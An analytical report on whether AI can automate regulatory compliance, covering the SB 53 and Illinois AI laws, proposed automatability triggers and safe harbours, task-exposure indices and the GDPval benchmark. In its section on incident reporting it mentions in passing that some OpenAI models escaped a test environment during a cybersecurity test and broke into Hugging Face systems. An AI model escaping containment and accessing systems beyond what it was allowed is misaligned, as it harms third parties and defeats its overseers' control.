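# Certifying that a compliance task can be automated

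## Compliance tasks and the proposal to tie laws to their automation

Regulatory compliance is the work a firm does to meet its legal duties. A bank screens its customers for money laundering, a drug maker files the results of its trials, and a company that trains large AI models publishes reports on how it tested them. Much of this work consists of reading rules, gathering records, writing documents and sending them to an authority, and AI systems have become good at all of these activities. Some legal scholars think lawmakers should take this into account when writing AI laws. Under one proposal, an AI law would take effect only once AI tools can do the compliance work cheaply. Under another, a firm would face lighter enforcement if it used a tool the government had approved. Both proposals need someone to certify accurately that a machine can do a particular compliance task, because the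 certificate would determine whether a law takes effect or enforcement becomes lighter.

A compliance task is a single piece of compliance work, such as writing a transparency report, testing a model or reporting an incident. Compliance is automated when AI systems do these tasks with little or no human labour. A task is automatable if an AI system can do it without a person doing the work, within a stated error rate and at a stated cost. The definition includes the error rate and cost because almost any office task is automatable if mistakes and money do not matter.

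### What AI laws require of firms

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and shows what compliance tasks can look like. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, has the full text as *California SB 53* (2025). When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the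 risks from its internal use of its models. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which Bailey (2026), in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, describes as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois act, signed on 6 July 2026, goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, starting in 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

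Some of these duties are paperwork and others are changes in conduct, and a single sentence of a statute can contain both. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A language model can draft such a framework quickly. Implementing it means running the risk assessments, protecting unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) from theft, and perhaps holding back a release. A company that postpones a profitable product loses the same revenue whether a person or a machine wrote the framework that required the delay.

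Writers on this subject define compliance costs differently. The legal scholar Paul Ohm of Georgetown University, in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), counts only the effort of complying. He includes sophisticated work that has so far needed human judgement and coordination, but excludes the changes in behaviour that a law exists to bring about. For example, if a law banned facial recognition, he would not count the real expense to the police of dismantling their systems as a compliance burden. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, use a broader definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which includes both administrative costs, such as producing documents, and substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product. Ohm's forecast that compliance costs will fall almost to nothing and O'Keefe and Frazier's forecast that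 they will fall therefore cover different sets of costs.

Some costs lie outside both definitions. A firm that moves engineers from product work to compliance loses whatever those engineers would have built. Customers also lose if a product never appears. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that Europe's data protection law drove about a third of available apps out of the Google Play Store.

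### Ohm's "compliance zero"

Ohm argues that AI will bring the cost of compliance so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. If he is right, one of the most common objections to new regulation no longer applies, and regulation no longer burdens small firms more than large ones.

He argues that compliance is mostly the simpler, more routine kind of legal work, and cites as evidence the one-year, often online, compliance degrees that American law schools now offer. Research findings on AI and legal work should therefore apply even more strongly to compliance. Language models can pass the bar exam, and in randomised experiments law students worked faster with AI tools and did better work on most tasks.

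Ohm then goes through the European Union's AI Act, which critics have called cripplingly burdensome. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires companies to keep technical documentation, describe how they collected and checked their training data, and write instructions for use. Ohm matches each duty to something that current models do well and concludes that all of them "can be partially or entirely automated".

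Ohm's last piece of evidence is a court case. LAION, a German nonprofit, had compiled a list of web addresses for billions of images, and copyright owners sued it in Hamburg. German law lets owners opt out of having their work mined for data if they do so in a "machine readable" way. These owners had opted out only in terms of service written in ordinary human language. The court held that this was enough because present-day language models can find and understand such terms, so it had in effect found that a compliance task could be automated. Nothing in Ohm's account suggests that the court asked how often the models make mistakes.

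Ohm acknowledges that a short essay cannot prove the thesis. Its weakest point is the phrase "partially or entirely", because a task that AI does in part still needs a person for the rest, and that person may have to read everything the AI produced. His main examples also cannot yet be checked against a record of compliance, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The EU delayed them partly because companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed.

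Sceptics may reply that language models invent facts and that the technology industry overpromises. Ohm answers that time will tell, and that if AI is too error-prone for routine compliance work, the case for regulating it grows stronger. That may well be true, but it does not help a firm that has to comply in the meantime.

Others take a broadly similar view. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that AI companies will not be able to comply at the necessary speed and scale unless algorithms do the work. Healey and Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, expect AI to remove much of the burden of duplicative cybersecurity rules.

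### Tasks that resist automation

Even Ohm does not expect the cost of compliance to reach zero. Running AI agents costs money, and he says software alone cannot satisfy rules that require scrutiny by a company's board, review by an oversight committee, or consultation with users or the public. Compliance with badly drafted or ambiguous rules will also be hard to automate.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect more compliance work to remain unautomated than Ohm does. Their forecast covers AI agents that work through a computer, so it excludes guarding a data centre. They also exclude work that by its nature needs people, such as human red-teaming, in which people try to provoke an AI system into harmful behaviour so that the developer can fix it. Automation also cannot shorten a legally required waiting period, such as a six-month wait before a developer may release a model's weights.

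A software agent can't provide physical security, though better robots might change that. Software can't replace a waiting period, a board vote or a human red team because of how the legislature wrote the rule, so automating these would take an amendment. The same is true where the law requires a human to be accountable for the result. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) gives the example of company audits, where AI can draft the numbers but only a chartered accountant can certify the statements, because the liability for a wrong certificate is severe. The Illinois audit is somewhat similar. The auditor may use any software, but the developer has to retain an outside party and, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, give that party access to its unredacted materials.

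Some parts of a compliance duty can be easier to automate than others, as incident reporting shows. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped the test environment during an in-house cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. Language models are good at writing up such events. Deciding whether the law requires a report is harder, as the Institute for Law & AI shows in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, which fits poorly with incidents that involve the underlying models. The European Commission has issued guidelines that stretch the term to cover serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding.

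Whether compliance can be automated therefore depends on the task, and one law usually requires several kinds of task. O'Keefe and Frazier write of compliance becoming "largely automatable", which leaves open how much work may remain for people. If Illinois had delayed its whole act until AI could do all the compliance work, the annual audit alone might have prevented the act from ever taking effect.

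### The automatability trigger

O'Keefe, research director of the Institute for Law & AI, and Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, say they are usually on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI. They start with a question that Ohm mostly passes over, which is when a legislature should act if compliance will become cheap but is not cheap yet, and nobody knows when it will be. Acting now may impose costs on firms that waiting a few years would have avoided, but a legislature that waits may never act.

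Under the proposed automatability trigger, the legislature passes a law now but suspends its effect until an official named in the act finds that an automated tool has reached the performance and price the act requires. The duties begin a short period after that finding, and enforcement can then start. O'Keefe has suggested that a company facing enforcement might challenge the finding in court. Frazier classes the trigger as a "sunrise clause", which makes a law wait for an event. Some American states, for instance, allow a new occupational licence only after a study has shown a need for it.

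In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), a shorter version of their paper, O'Keefe and Frazier present the trigger as a trade between two camps. One camp wants to regulate early because it does not believe the other's promise to regulate later, and a trigger written into law makes that promise credible. The trigger should also attract software companies, which can foresee a market for the tool that would bring the law into effect. And it would cap costs for every regulated firm. Existing AI laws mostly rely on thresholds of computing power, which do not lower the cost but limit it to firms that can afford it.

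The paper uses a hypothetical bill to show how a trigger might read. The bill would fine anyone who exported the weights of certain neural networks without authorisation. It would cover a network that took more than $10 million of computing to train and gave real help to someone trying to make biological weapons. Help would count as real if it made a person without advanced training in synthetic biology 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or let them do it at half the cost, compared with using only the internet. Checking this today requires manual evaluation by experts, which a large company can afford but a smaller one may not.

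The requirements of the bill would begin one month after the Secretary of Commerce, using "reasonable discretion", determined that an automated system existed which met five conditions:

1. The system can tell whether a given neural network falls under the act.
2. It wrongly flags no more than 1% of the networks outside the act (the false positive rate) and wrongly clears no more than 1% of those inside it (the false negative rate).
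3. One evaluation costs no more than $10,000.
4. Every firm subject to the act can obtain the system on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
5. The system produces a summary of its analysis that a person can easily interpret and review.

The paper prints all its numbers in brackets as placeholders. In *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (2026), a podcast conversation between Alan Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, O'Keefe supposed that an evaluation might now cost about $1 million and called the figures made up. He advised members of Congress against copying the text into a bill.

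### What the official would have to establish

The clause concerns one task, sorting covered models from the rest. That is nearly all the paperwork under this hypothetical bill, because a firm that knows its model is not covered may export it freely. Under SB 53, a transparency law, by contrast, a developer can tell whether the law applies from its computing use and revenue, and the work starts after that. Error rates are also hard to carry over to transparency laws. A yes-or-no question has false positives and false negatives, but a risk summary can be wrong through omission, vagueness or misplaced emphasis, and a drafter would have to decide which of these count as errors before writing a percentage into the law.

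The official could measure the tool's error rate only against a reference standard, meaning an accepted correct verdict on each test model. The obvious candidate is the manual expert evaluation that the tool is supposed to replace. But if two teams of experts would disagree about more than 1% of the models, nobody can use their verdicts to show that the tool errs less often than that. Checking a 1% limit also requires many test models whose status is already known, and models that truly help people make pathogens may be rare.

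The price condition covers a single evaluation, so a developer that tests several versions of a model before release would pay several times. The $10,000 would also not include the hours its staff spend preparing the model and reading the result. The fifth condition presupposes that people will do some of that reading. This is a sensible precaution, but a tool could then satisfy the clause while a person still did part of the work.

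Making compliance tools widely available has a drawback, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge in a footnote. A tool that scores how well a model helps to engineer pathogens could serve as a training signal for someone who wanted to build such a model. Giving every regulated firm access to the tool protects small companies, but it also gives more people access to that signal.

Under the clause, the secretary need only find that a suitable system "exists", even if no firm has used it yet. The clause provides no procedure for withdrawing the finding if the vendor closes or the tool does not work on new kinds of model. It also does not require the secretary to make a determination at all. O'Keefe and Frazier concede this last gap and say that a hostile administration could exploit it. Frazier has suggested a fixed fallback date as one remedy.

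The authors' most important concession is that policymakers would have to define and measure how far AI reduces costs, which "seems difficult to do even in isolation". They add that making sure the measure predicts what regulated firms will really save seems harder still. The trigger works only if somebody can do both. The $10,000 cap avoids part of the difficulty by replacing savings, which are hard to observe, with a price that anyone can read off an invoice.

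### The approved-tool safe harbour

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose using a finding about tools to lighten existing duties, whereas the trigger uses one to bring duties into force. If officials can identify tools that let a firm comply at acceptable cost, the law could favour firms that adopt them. Inspectors might visit such a firm less often or examine it less closely. In an enforcement action, a court might presume that the firm had complied unless the regulator proved otherwise. The strongest version would treat proper use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits. A rule that protects a firm from some liability in return for a specified step is called a safe harbour.

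Two existing laws offer similar protection. The EU AI Act lets developers of general-purpose models rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, and LawAI lists OpenAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter. SB 53 treats a developer as having met its incident-reporting duties if it follows a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. Both laws protect developers who follow a set of rules, and O'Keefe and Frazier would extend that protection to developers who run a piece of software.

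Under the proposal, a firm would lose protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information or knowingly manipulated it, and the tool itself should resist manipulation. Regulators would need confidence that the tool achieves the intended safety results "in deployment settings". Preferably, several vendors would offer approved tools, so that none could charge monopoly prices.

These conditions require more evidence than the trigger clause does. To fire the trigger, an official needs one tool that is accurate and cheap enough. To approve a tool for a safe harbour, the official needs grounds for believing that a firm that runs it properly will keep complying, using its own data and staff. The safe harbour also rewards firms for a passing result, which gives them a reason to aim at the result rather than at compliance. On the podcast, Frazier answered that worry by saying that automated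 compliance only takes over background work and offers no special relief in return. That answer fits the trigger but not the safe harbour, which is meant to offer relief.

### Four claims inside one word

A vendor, scholar or official who calls a task automatable may mean any of four things. The weakest claim is that AI could help with the task. A stronger claim is that an AI system passes tests of the task, and a still stronger one is that the system is reliable in real firms with untidy records. A law that binds many firms also depends on a fourth claim, that all of them can afford the tool.

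*Governance-as-Code*, a paper from September 2026, gives good evidence that AI could help with compliance. It describes software that checks a system against the EU AI Act. A manual audit of one chatbot had taken 72 hours. The software reproduced every finding, including the three that could have led to penalties, in 18 hours. People spent 14 of those hours reviewing the failures that the software had flagged. By the definition given above, the collection of evidence had become automatable, at least for this chatbot, but the audit as a whole had not.

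Ohm's evidence from the bar exam supports the claim that AI passes tests, but he has less evidence that it is reliable in use. An exam question states the relevant facts, whereas a compliance officer has to find them, often by asking busy colleagues. Ohm mentions reports that Meta will automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, but that figure only shows how much work the company plans to hand over, not how often the AI will make mistakes.

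Affordability depends on who has to pay. *PASTA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI systems against several policies at once, lists the prices of commercial compliance platforms. Collibra's costs $170,000 a year, and Credo AI and OpenLayer do not publish theirs. Frazier puts a startup's usual spending at about $55,000 a month, so one Collibra licence would cost it roughly three months' spending. The same licence is a negligible expense for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, the kind of firm that bears SB 53's heavier duties. The imaginary bill falls in between. At its threshold of $10 million in computing, a $1 million evaluation adds a tenth to the cost of training a model, and a $10,000 evaluation adds a thousandth.

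None of the four claims guarantees the next. A tool may perform very well but cost too much for small firms, or it may be cheap but fail on records its makers never saw. The sample clause explicitly covers accuracy and price, but it does not specify whether the 1% limits apply to performance on a test set or when firms use the tool, so a secretary could sign the finding on test results alone.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong finding

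If the secretary certifies a tool before it is ready, firms just above the threshold suffer first, because they must pay for the manual work the law was meant to spare them. The largest companies are barely affected because, as Frazier points out, they already employ hundreds of lawyers. Certifying a tool too early can therefore entrench the incumbents whose advantage the trigger was supposed to limit. It can also harm the public. If the tool's true false negative rate is 10%, one in ten dangerous models will pass a government-certified test as harmless, and a firm that has paid for a passing result has little reason to look further.

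If good tools exist but the secretary does not certify that the task can be automated, whether from caution, neglect or hostility to the law, the people the law would have protected bear the risk in the meantime. O'Keefe's example is an engineered pathogen, and he notes that Covid-19 cost trillions of dollars. Companies that built tools in expectation of a market lose their investment. Those who gave up early regulation in exchange for a promise of later regulation are left with no regulation.

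O'Keefe and Frazier think the danger of acting too late is limited, because an AI system too weak to automate compliance is probably too weak to cause the worst harms. They confine this argument to risks that grow with general capability. Frazier gave an example of a different kind of risk on the podcast, where he said that an AI companion that pushes young users towards harmful behaviour does not need much computing power. Such harms can arrive well before a tool that checks for them, and an automation trigger would leave them unregulated until the tool existed.

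If an official mistakenly grants a safe harbour for a faulty tool, people injured by the firm's product may face a legal presumption that the firm was careful, or be barred from suing at all. Wrongly refusing a sound tool leaves firms paying for manual work, which burdens small firms most.

The sample clause sets the same 1% limit on the tool's false positives and false negatives. Wrongly flagging a model loses its developer an export sale or leads to a dispute with the government, while wrongly clearing one could help somebody make a pathogen. A legislature that copied the clause would therefore probably want a much stricter limit on false negatives than on false positives.

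## Task-exposure indices

A task-exposure index measures how much AI could help with the tasks that make up a job, or how much people already use AI for them. Economists were scoring jobs for their susceptibility to automation years before anyone proposed making a law depend on whether work can be automated. Published indices cover nearly every American occupation, so an official who had to certify that compliance work was automatable could look up a score in minutes. But the score would show only whether AI could help with the work, which is the weakest sense of "automatable", and it would depend a good deal on who computed it.

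### Building an index

Most indices start from O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It lists the tasks in about a thousand occupations and marks many of the tasks as core or supplemental. Researchers rate every task for how useful AI would be, then average the ratings within each occupation, usually giving more weight to the tasks that matter most or take the most time.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, set the pattern that much later work follows. Human raters and, separately, OpenAI's model GPT-4 judged whether a language model would at least halve the time that a worker of average skill needs for a task, with no loss of quality. They sorted the tasks into three main groups:

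- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone would halve the time, as with translating a text or summarising a document of medium length.
- E2, exposure through added software: the chatbot alone might not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on top of it that would, such as a tool that searches a firm's own records.
- E0, no exposure: the time would not fall by half, or the task needs a high degree of human interaction.

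Raters gave tasks that depend on images a separate label, E3, which the analysis merges with E2.

The ratings yield three scores for each occupation. The lowest is the share of the occupation's tasks rated E1. The middle score adds half of the share rated E2, and the highest adds all of it. Eloundou and colleagues halved the E2 share because a firm would have to invest in the extra software before it saved any time. They mostly report the middle score and usually count core tasks double.

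Measured exposure depends heavily on which of the three scores is used. By the human ratings, only 3% of American workers had more than half of their tasks exposed on the lowest score, while up to 49% had half or more exposed on the highest.

### Compliance officers, scored three ways

The careers page *Compliance Officers* reproduces tasks from O\*NET's entry for that occupation, and the table below rates them by the 2023 rubric. The ratings are illustrative, and other raters could reasonably disagree with several. O\*NET treats testing applicants as a single task. The table splits it in two because software could run a written exam but could not supervise a driving test.

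| Task | O\*NET status | Illustrative rating |
|---|---|---|
| Write reports on activities and decisions | Core | E1 |
| Report violations to the right board or agency | Core | E1 |
| Advise licence holders on the rules | Core | E1 |
| Evaluate applications and records | Core | E2 |
| Warn violators about penalties | Core | E2 |
| Issue licences to people who meet the standard | Supplemental | E2 |
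| Collect licence fees | Supplemental | E2 |
| Give oral or written tests | Supplemental | E2 |
| Interview officials, specialists or applicants | Core | E0 |
| Give road or flight tests | Supplemental | E0 |

Three of the ten tasks are E1, five are E2 and two are E0. With equal weights, the lowest score is 0.30, the middle score is 0.30 plus half of 0.50, or 0.55, and the highest is 0.80. If a statute set a threshold of 0.5, compliance work would meet it on the middle and highest scores but not on the lowest, even though all three use the same ratings. Counting core tasks double changes the scores to 0.38, 0.59 and 0.81.

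Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found the same effect across the whole economy in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, where they took the 2023 ratings and varied only the credit given to E2. With no credit, 5.5 million American workers were in occupations that scored above 0.5. With half credit there were 36.2 million, and with full credit 74.1 million. They conclude that no data can settle which figure is right, because the weight expresses how much software not yet built should count today.

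A legislature could choose among the three scores by checking the wording of its own clause. The sample trigger that O'Keefe and Frazier drafted requires that a suitable system exist. An E2 rating means only that a rater could imagine such a system, so only the E1 score fits that wording.

### Indices from actual use

Other indices use records of what people do with AI products. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, published in March 2026, introduced "observed exposure". A task counts if the 2023 ratings classed it as feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely get full weight, and tasks they do together with it get half. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each job, weighted by the time they take.

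The 2023 ratings implied that AI could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude's observed use covered 33%. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills, which the 2023 raters marked as fully exposed but never appeared in Claude's traffic. The reasons Anthropic offers for such gaps include legal constraints and the need for human checks, both of which are common in compliance.

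Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, built Microsoft's "applicability score" from 200,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. They first discard any work activity that accounts for less than 0.05% of use. They then multiply each remaining activity's weight in the job by the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task and by the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity that makes up a fifth of a job, with shares of 80% and 50%, adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08, to the job's score. To separate helping with an activity from performing it, they calculate one score for what users were trying to achieve and another for what the AI did, then average the two into a summary score.

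These measures add evidence that people find AI useful for a task in practice. Microsoft's also adds a rough measure of success, though one far from an error rate. Another AI model judged whether Copilot had completed each task. When people made similar judgements in a follow-up study, they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance.

Anthropic's measure also depends on the older ratings. Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task GPT-4 rated E0 in 2023 scores zero no matter how often people now use Claude for it.

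### Agreement between indices and between raters

Task-exposure indices use very different data. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven measures, whose inputs include chatbot queries, GPT ratings of tasks, the text of AI patents and crowd-sourced judgements about which human abilities AI shares. Scores built in similar ways tend to agree. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combines several sources into one corrected score, which has a correlation of 0.96 with ratings by language models and 0.07 with a score based on patent text.

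These indices may agree because they share a flaw. Rai argues in *AIOE and Eloundou (2024) Largely Capture Cognitive Content; Webb (2020) Does Not* that two of the most cited indices, including GPT-4's 2023 ratings, largely measure how much of a job is mental work. If so, a high score for compliance work would show little more than that the work is mostly mental.

Indices that correlate well overall can still differ on the occupations closest to compliance. Tomlinson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 ratings, but they score legal support workers, the group that includes paralegals, at 0.06, the same as construction helpers. Mouchel and colleagues score paralegals at 0.86 in the version of their index fitted to Claude usage, up from 0.53 in the 2023 ratings. Although the scales differ, Tomlinson and colleagues rank this work near the bottom of the economy, while Mouchel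 and colleagues rank it near the top.

Changing the AI model that rates the tasks can matter as much as changing the method. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three newer models the 2023 rubric and identical tasks. The models agreed on as few as 57% of the labels, and mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, ran a larger test on British jobs, with nine models and a threshold of 25% time saved. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Successive models from one company differed as much as models from different companies. The models agreed much more closely on how the jobs ranked, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92.

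The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also uses ranks in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, released with its employment projections in August 2026. The categories combine five indices, including the 2023 ratings and the Anthropic and Microsoft measures. BLS converts each score into a rank among occupations, which removes much of the disagreement between indices about the level of exposure, and sorts the occupations into four groups from low to very high. But some occupation always ranks highest, even if AI can do none of its work reliably, so a rank cannot show that a task has become automatable. BLS warns that "very high" does not imply an absolute level of exposure.

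Some AI ratings are more stable than these, and a better rubric evidently helps. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) drops the question about halved time and has models rate how well AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The task ratings from three models had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), by Dominski and Lee, reports a reliability above 0.98 for its occupation scores, where 1 is perfect consistency.

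Part of that reliability, however, comes from averaging about 22 tasks per occupation, which lets errors on single tasks cancel out. By the formula Dominski and Lee used, a reliability of 0.98 over 22 tasks is compatible with only about 0.7 for one task. An official certifying a single compliance duty would be working with one task, so errors would not average out.

### Scores and later job outcomes

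Researchers also test indices against job outcomes. Anthropic found that an occupation's officially projected growth was 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure. The 2023 ratings alone had no such link to projected growth. Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. Hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into exposed occupations had fallen by about 14%, but this result was barely statistically significant.

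*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies that found stronger links between exposure and employment. In Dominski and Lee's data, employment fell by 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points in occupations with 10 points more exposure. Frank and colleagues found that no single index predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations.

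The choice of rater also affects these results. Yin and colleagues found that exposure was linked to significant county-level job losses under one model's ratings, but to a small gain that could have been chance under another's. Henseke and colleagues found that pay in more exposed British occupations fell relative to other pay after 2022 under all nine raters, but the decline had begun before ChatGPT appeared. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also reports an early decline. When Henseke and colleagues adjusted for how easily people can do a job from home, job advertisements were positively associated with exposure under seven raters and slightly negatively under two.

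Job outcomes are a poor test of whether a compliance task can be automated. Tomlinson and colleagues note that cash machines took over a central task of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers rose because banks opened more branches. If employment can rise when a machine takes over a task, a fall in employment is weak evidence that a machine can do the task.

### From help with a job to performance of a duty

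A tool can meet the 2023 rubric's threshold while a person still does much of the work. The software audit described in *Governance-as-Code* met it easily, although most of the remaining hours were human review. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish helping workers from displacing them. They rate one of their examples, a doctor prescribing medication, as E2 and explain that a human must still make the final decision.

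"Equal quality" is a weak safeguard because it means only that the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. A regulator may not notice that a fluent risk summary leaves out a serious risk, and the rubric sets no limit on how often such errors can occur. Tests of AI output come closer to measuring the error rate.

Compliance tasks seem especially hard to rate this way. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have difficulty rating tasks where a regulation or norm calls for human oversight.

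Another difficulty is that O\*NET describes jobs rather than statutory duties. The tasks in the table above are mostly those of an official who grants licences. Peirce College's *Compliance Officers*, a copy of the O\*NET entry, describes the occupation as examining whether people and contracts conform to the rules on licences and permits, much of which is a regulator's work. The entry for *Compliance Managers* is closer to what a regulated firm needs, and includes keeping records of complaints, training staff and advising management.

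Neither list contains anything like California's duty to report critical safety incidents. Meeting that duty requires an engineer to notice the incident, a lawyer to decide whether the law covers it, and somebody to write the report. O\*NET would spread those steps over several occupations, so none of their scores would measure the duty as a whole.

Ratings also go out of date. Eloundou and colleagues told their raters to assume a model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it. They gave software that looks up current facts on the internet as an example of E2. Mouchel and colleagues treat web browsing as part of the basic system and also let it work in ordinary office software. BLS acknowledges that its three indices of theoretical exposure assume the AI of mid-2023 or earlier. An official who relied on an old E0 rating could withhold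 a finding long after a good tool had appeared.

Researchers who re-rate tasks usually change the rating method at the same time, so differences between old and new scores don't only reflect changes in AI. Mouchel and colleagues cut the score for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21, a drop that can't plausibly be due to AI getting worse since 2023. Their raters were fairly small AI models, which had to break each task into steps and judge it by the step that takes up most of the time. Models of that size may underestimate what the strongest systems can do.

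Usage data are more current, but they describe the people who chose a particular product. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of its business use. They also estimated the link between exposure and employment, changing only the source of the usage data. The estimate varied by a factor of 1.9, and its sign reversed when they switched from Claude's consumer data to its business data. Reweighting Claude's users to match the workforce shrank the estimate by 93%.

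The usage logs of Claude and Copilot could miss the users who matter for compliance. Lawyers often use specialised services, and the logs don't include their work there or a bank's use of its own screening system. Heavy use shows that workers find a tool convenient, but they may still correct every draft.

### Screening the duties in a bill

An index still helps a legislator decide early on which duties deserve a closer look. The committee's staff could use the rubric without the published scores. They would list the duties in the bill, divide each one into steps, and ask people who do such work, along with several AI models, to rate the steps. Since raters agree more on the order of the steps than on their exact scores, the staff would use the ratings to rank what to test, without setting a cut-off. Mouchel and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds an index for policy state the choices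 behind it, report the results under plausible alternatives, and re-estimate it as AI changes. Michelle Yin, in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), likewise advises policymakers against relying on one model's estimate.

The exercise would fairly quickly sort the work required by SB 53 and the Illinois act. Drafting a transparency report from facts the developer already holds looks like E1, so the next step would be testing existing tools on it. The regular summary of risks from internal use looks like E2, because software would need access to the developer's records. Staff could ask whether anyone sells such software and what it costs. Whether automation would be worth the cost is a separate question.

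Low ratings also need checking. Mouchel and colleagues' usage-fitted index rated 23.6% of the tasks for which Anthropic had recorded use as E0, mostly because drafting was only part of the task and the slowest part was something else. A duty rated E0 may therefore contain a step that a machine could take over. If the wording of the statute prevents automation, as with Illinois's requirement of an independent auditor, the legislature could leave that duty out of the trigger and give it an ordinary start date.

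## Benchmarks of professional and compliance work

A task-exposure index records what raters think an AI system could do, while a benchmark grades work the system has done.

The makers of a benchmark have to choose tasks that represent the work, give every system the same files, decide what counts as a good enough result, and pick a rule for combining the grades into one number. Each step leaves out part of the work. Suppose a benchmark for California's incident reports gave the system a folder of logs and asked for a report. The score would measure how well the system writes up incidents that an engineer has already noticed, but not whether the system would have noticed them itself.

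### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure AI on the everyday work of professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the American economy. It includes the four or five occupations with the largest total pay in each sector, excluding those that involve mostly physical work. Compliance officers are one of the resulting 44 occupations. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists them under government, with social workers and police supervisors.

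Patwardhan and colleagues put each occupation in the sector that employs most of its members, which placed compliance officers under government. They recruited task writers with experience in both the occupation and the sector, so the compliance tasks probably come from people who worked for public bodies, and may have more to do with checking other people's compliance than with a firm's own filings. Some tasks under other occupations are closer to what a regulated firm does. In one of the publicly released tasks for accountants and auditors, for instance, the auditor must test the accuracy of a spreadsheet of anti-financial-crime metrics.

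The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average. Each turned a piece of real work into a request, usually with reference files, and supplied a finished product as the human answer. A task takes an expert roughly seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, but the published results come from a "gold" subset of 220, five per occupation.

Another professional from the same occupation grades the results by reading the request and ranking two or more finished products without knowing which one a machine made. Each comparison takes over an hour. The headline score, usually called the win rate, is the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the AI's work as good as the human's or better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first round, at 47.6%.

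Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each attempt. The win rate for compliance officers rests on 45 comparisons per model, but these cover only five tasks, so a model that goes from losing every comparison on one task to winning them all gains 20 percentage points. The paper reports win rates by occupation only in a chart, and five tasks would support little more precision than that.

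Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. A pair of grades received full credit if they matched, half credit if only one grader had called a tie, and none if the graders preferred opposite products. Choosing at random, with no ties, would produce 50% agreement. Experienced professionals who read the same pair of documents therefore disagree quite often about which is better. This level of agreement is good enough for ranking AI models over hundreds of comparisons, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a document satisfies a legal duty, because a grader can prefer one of two filings when a regulator would reject both.

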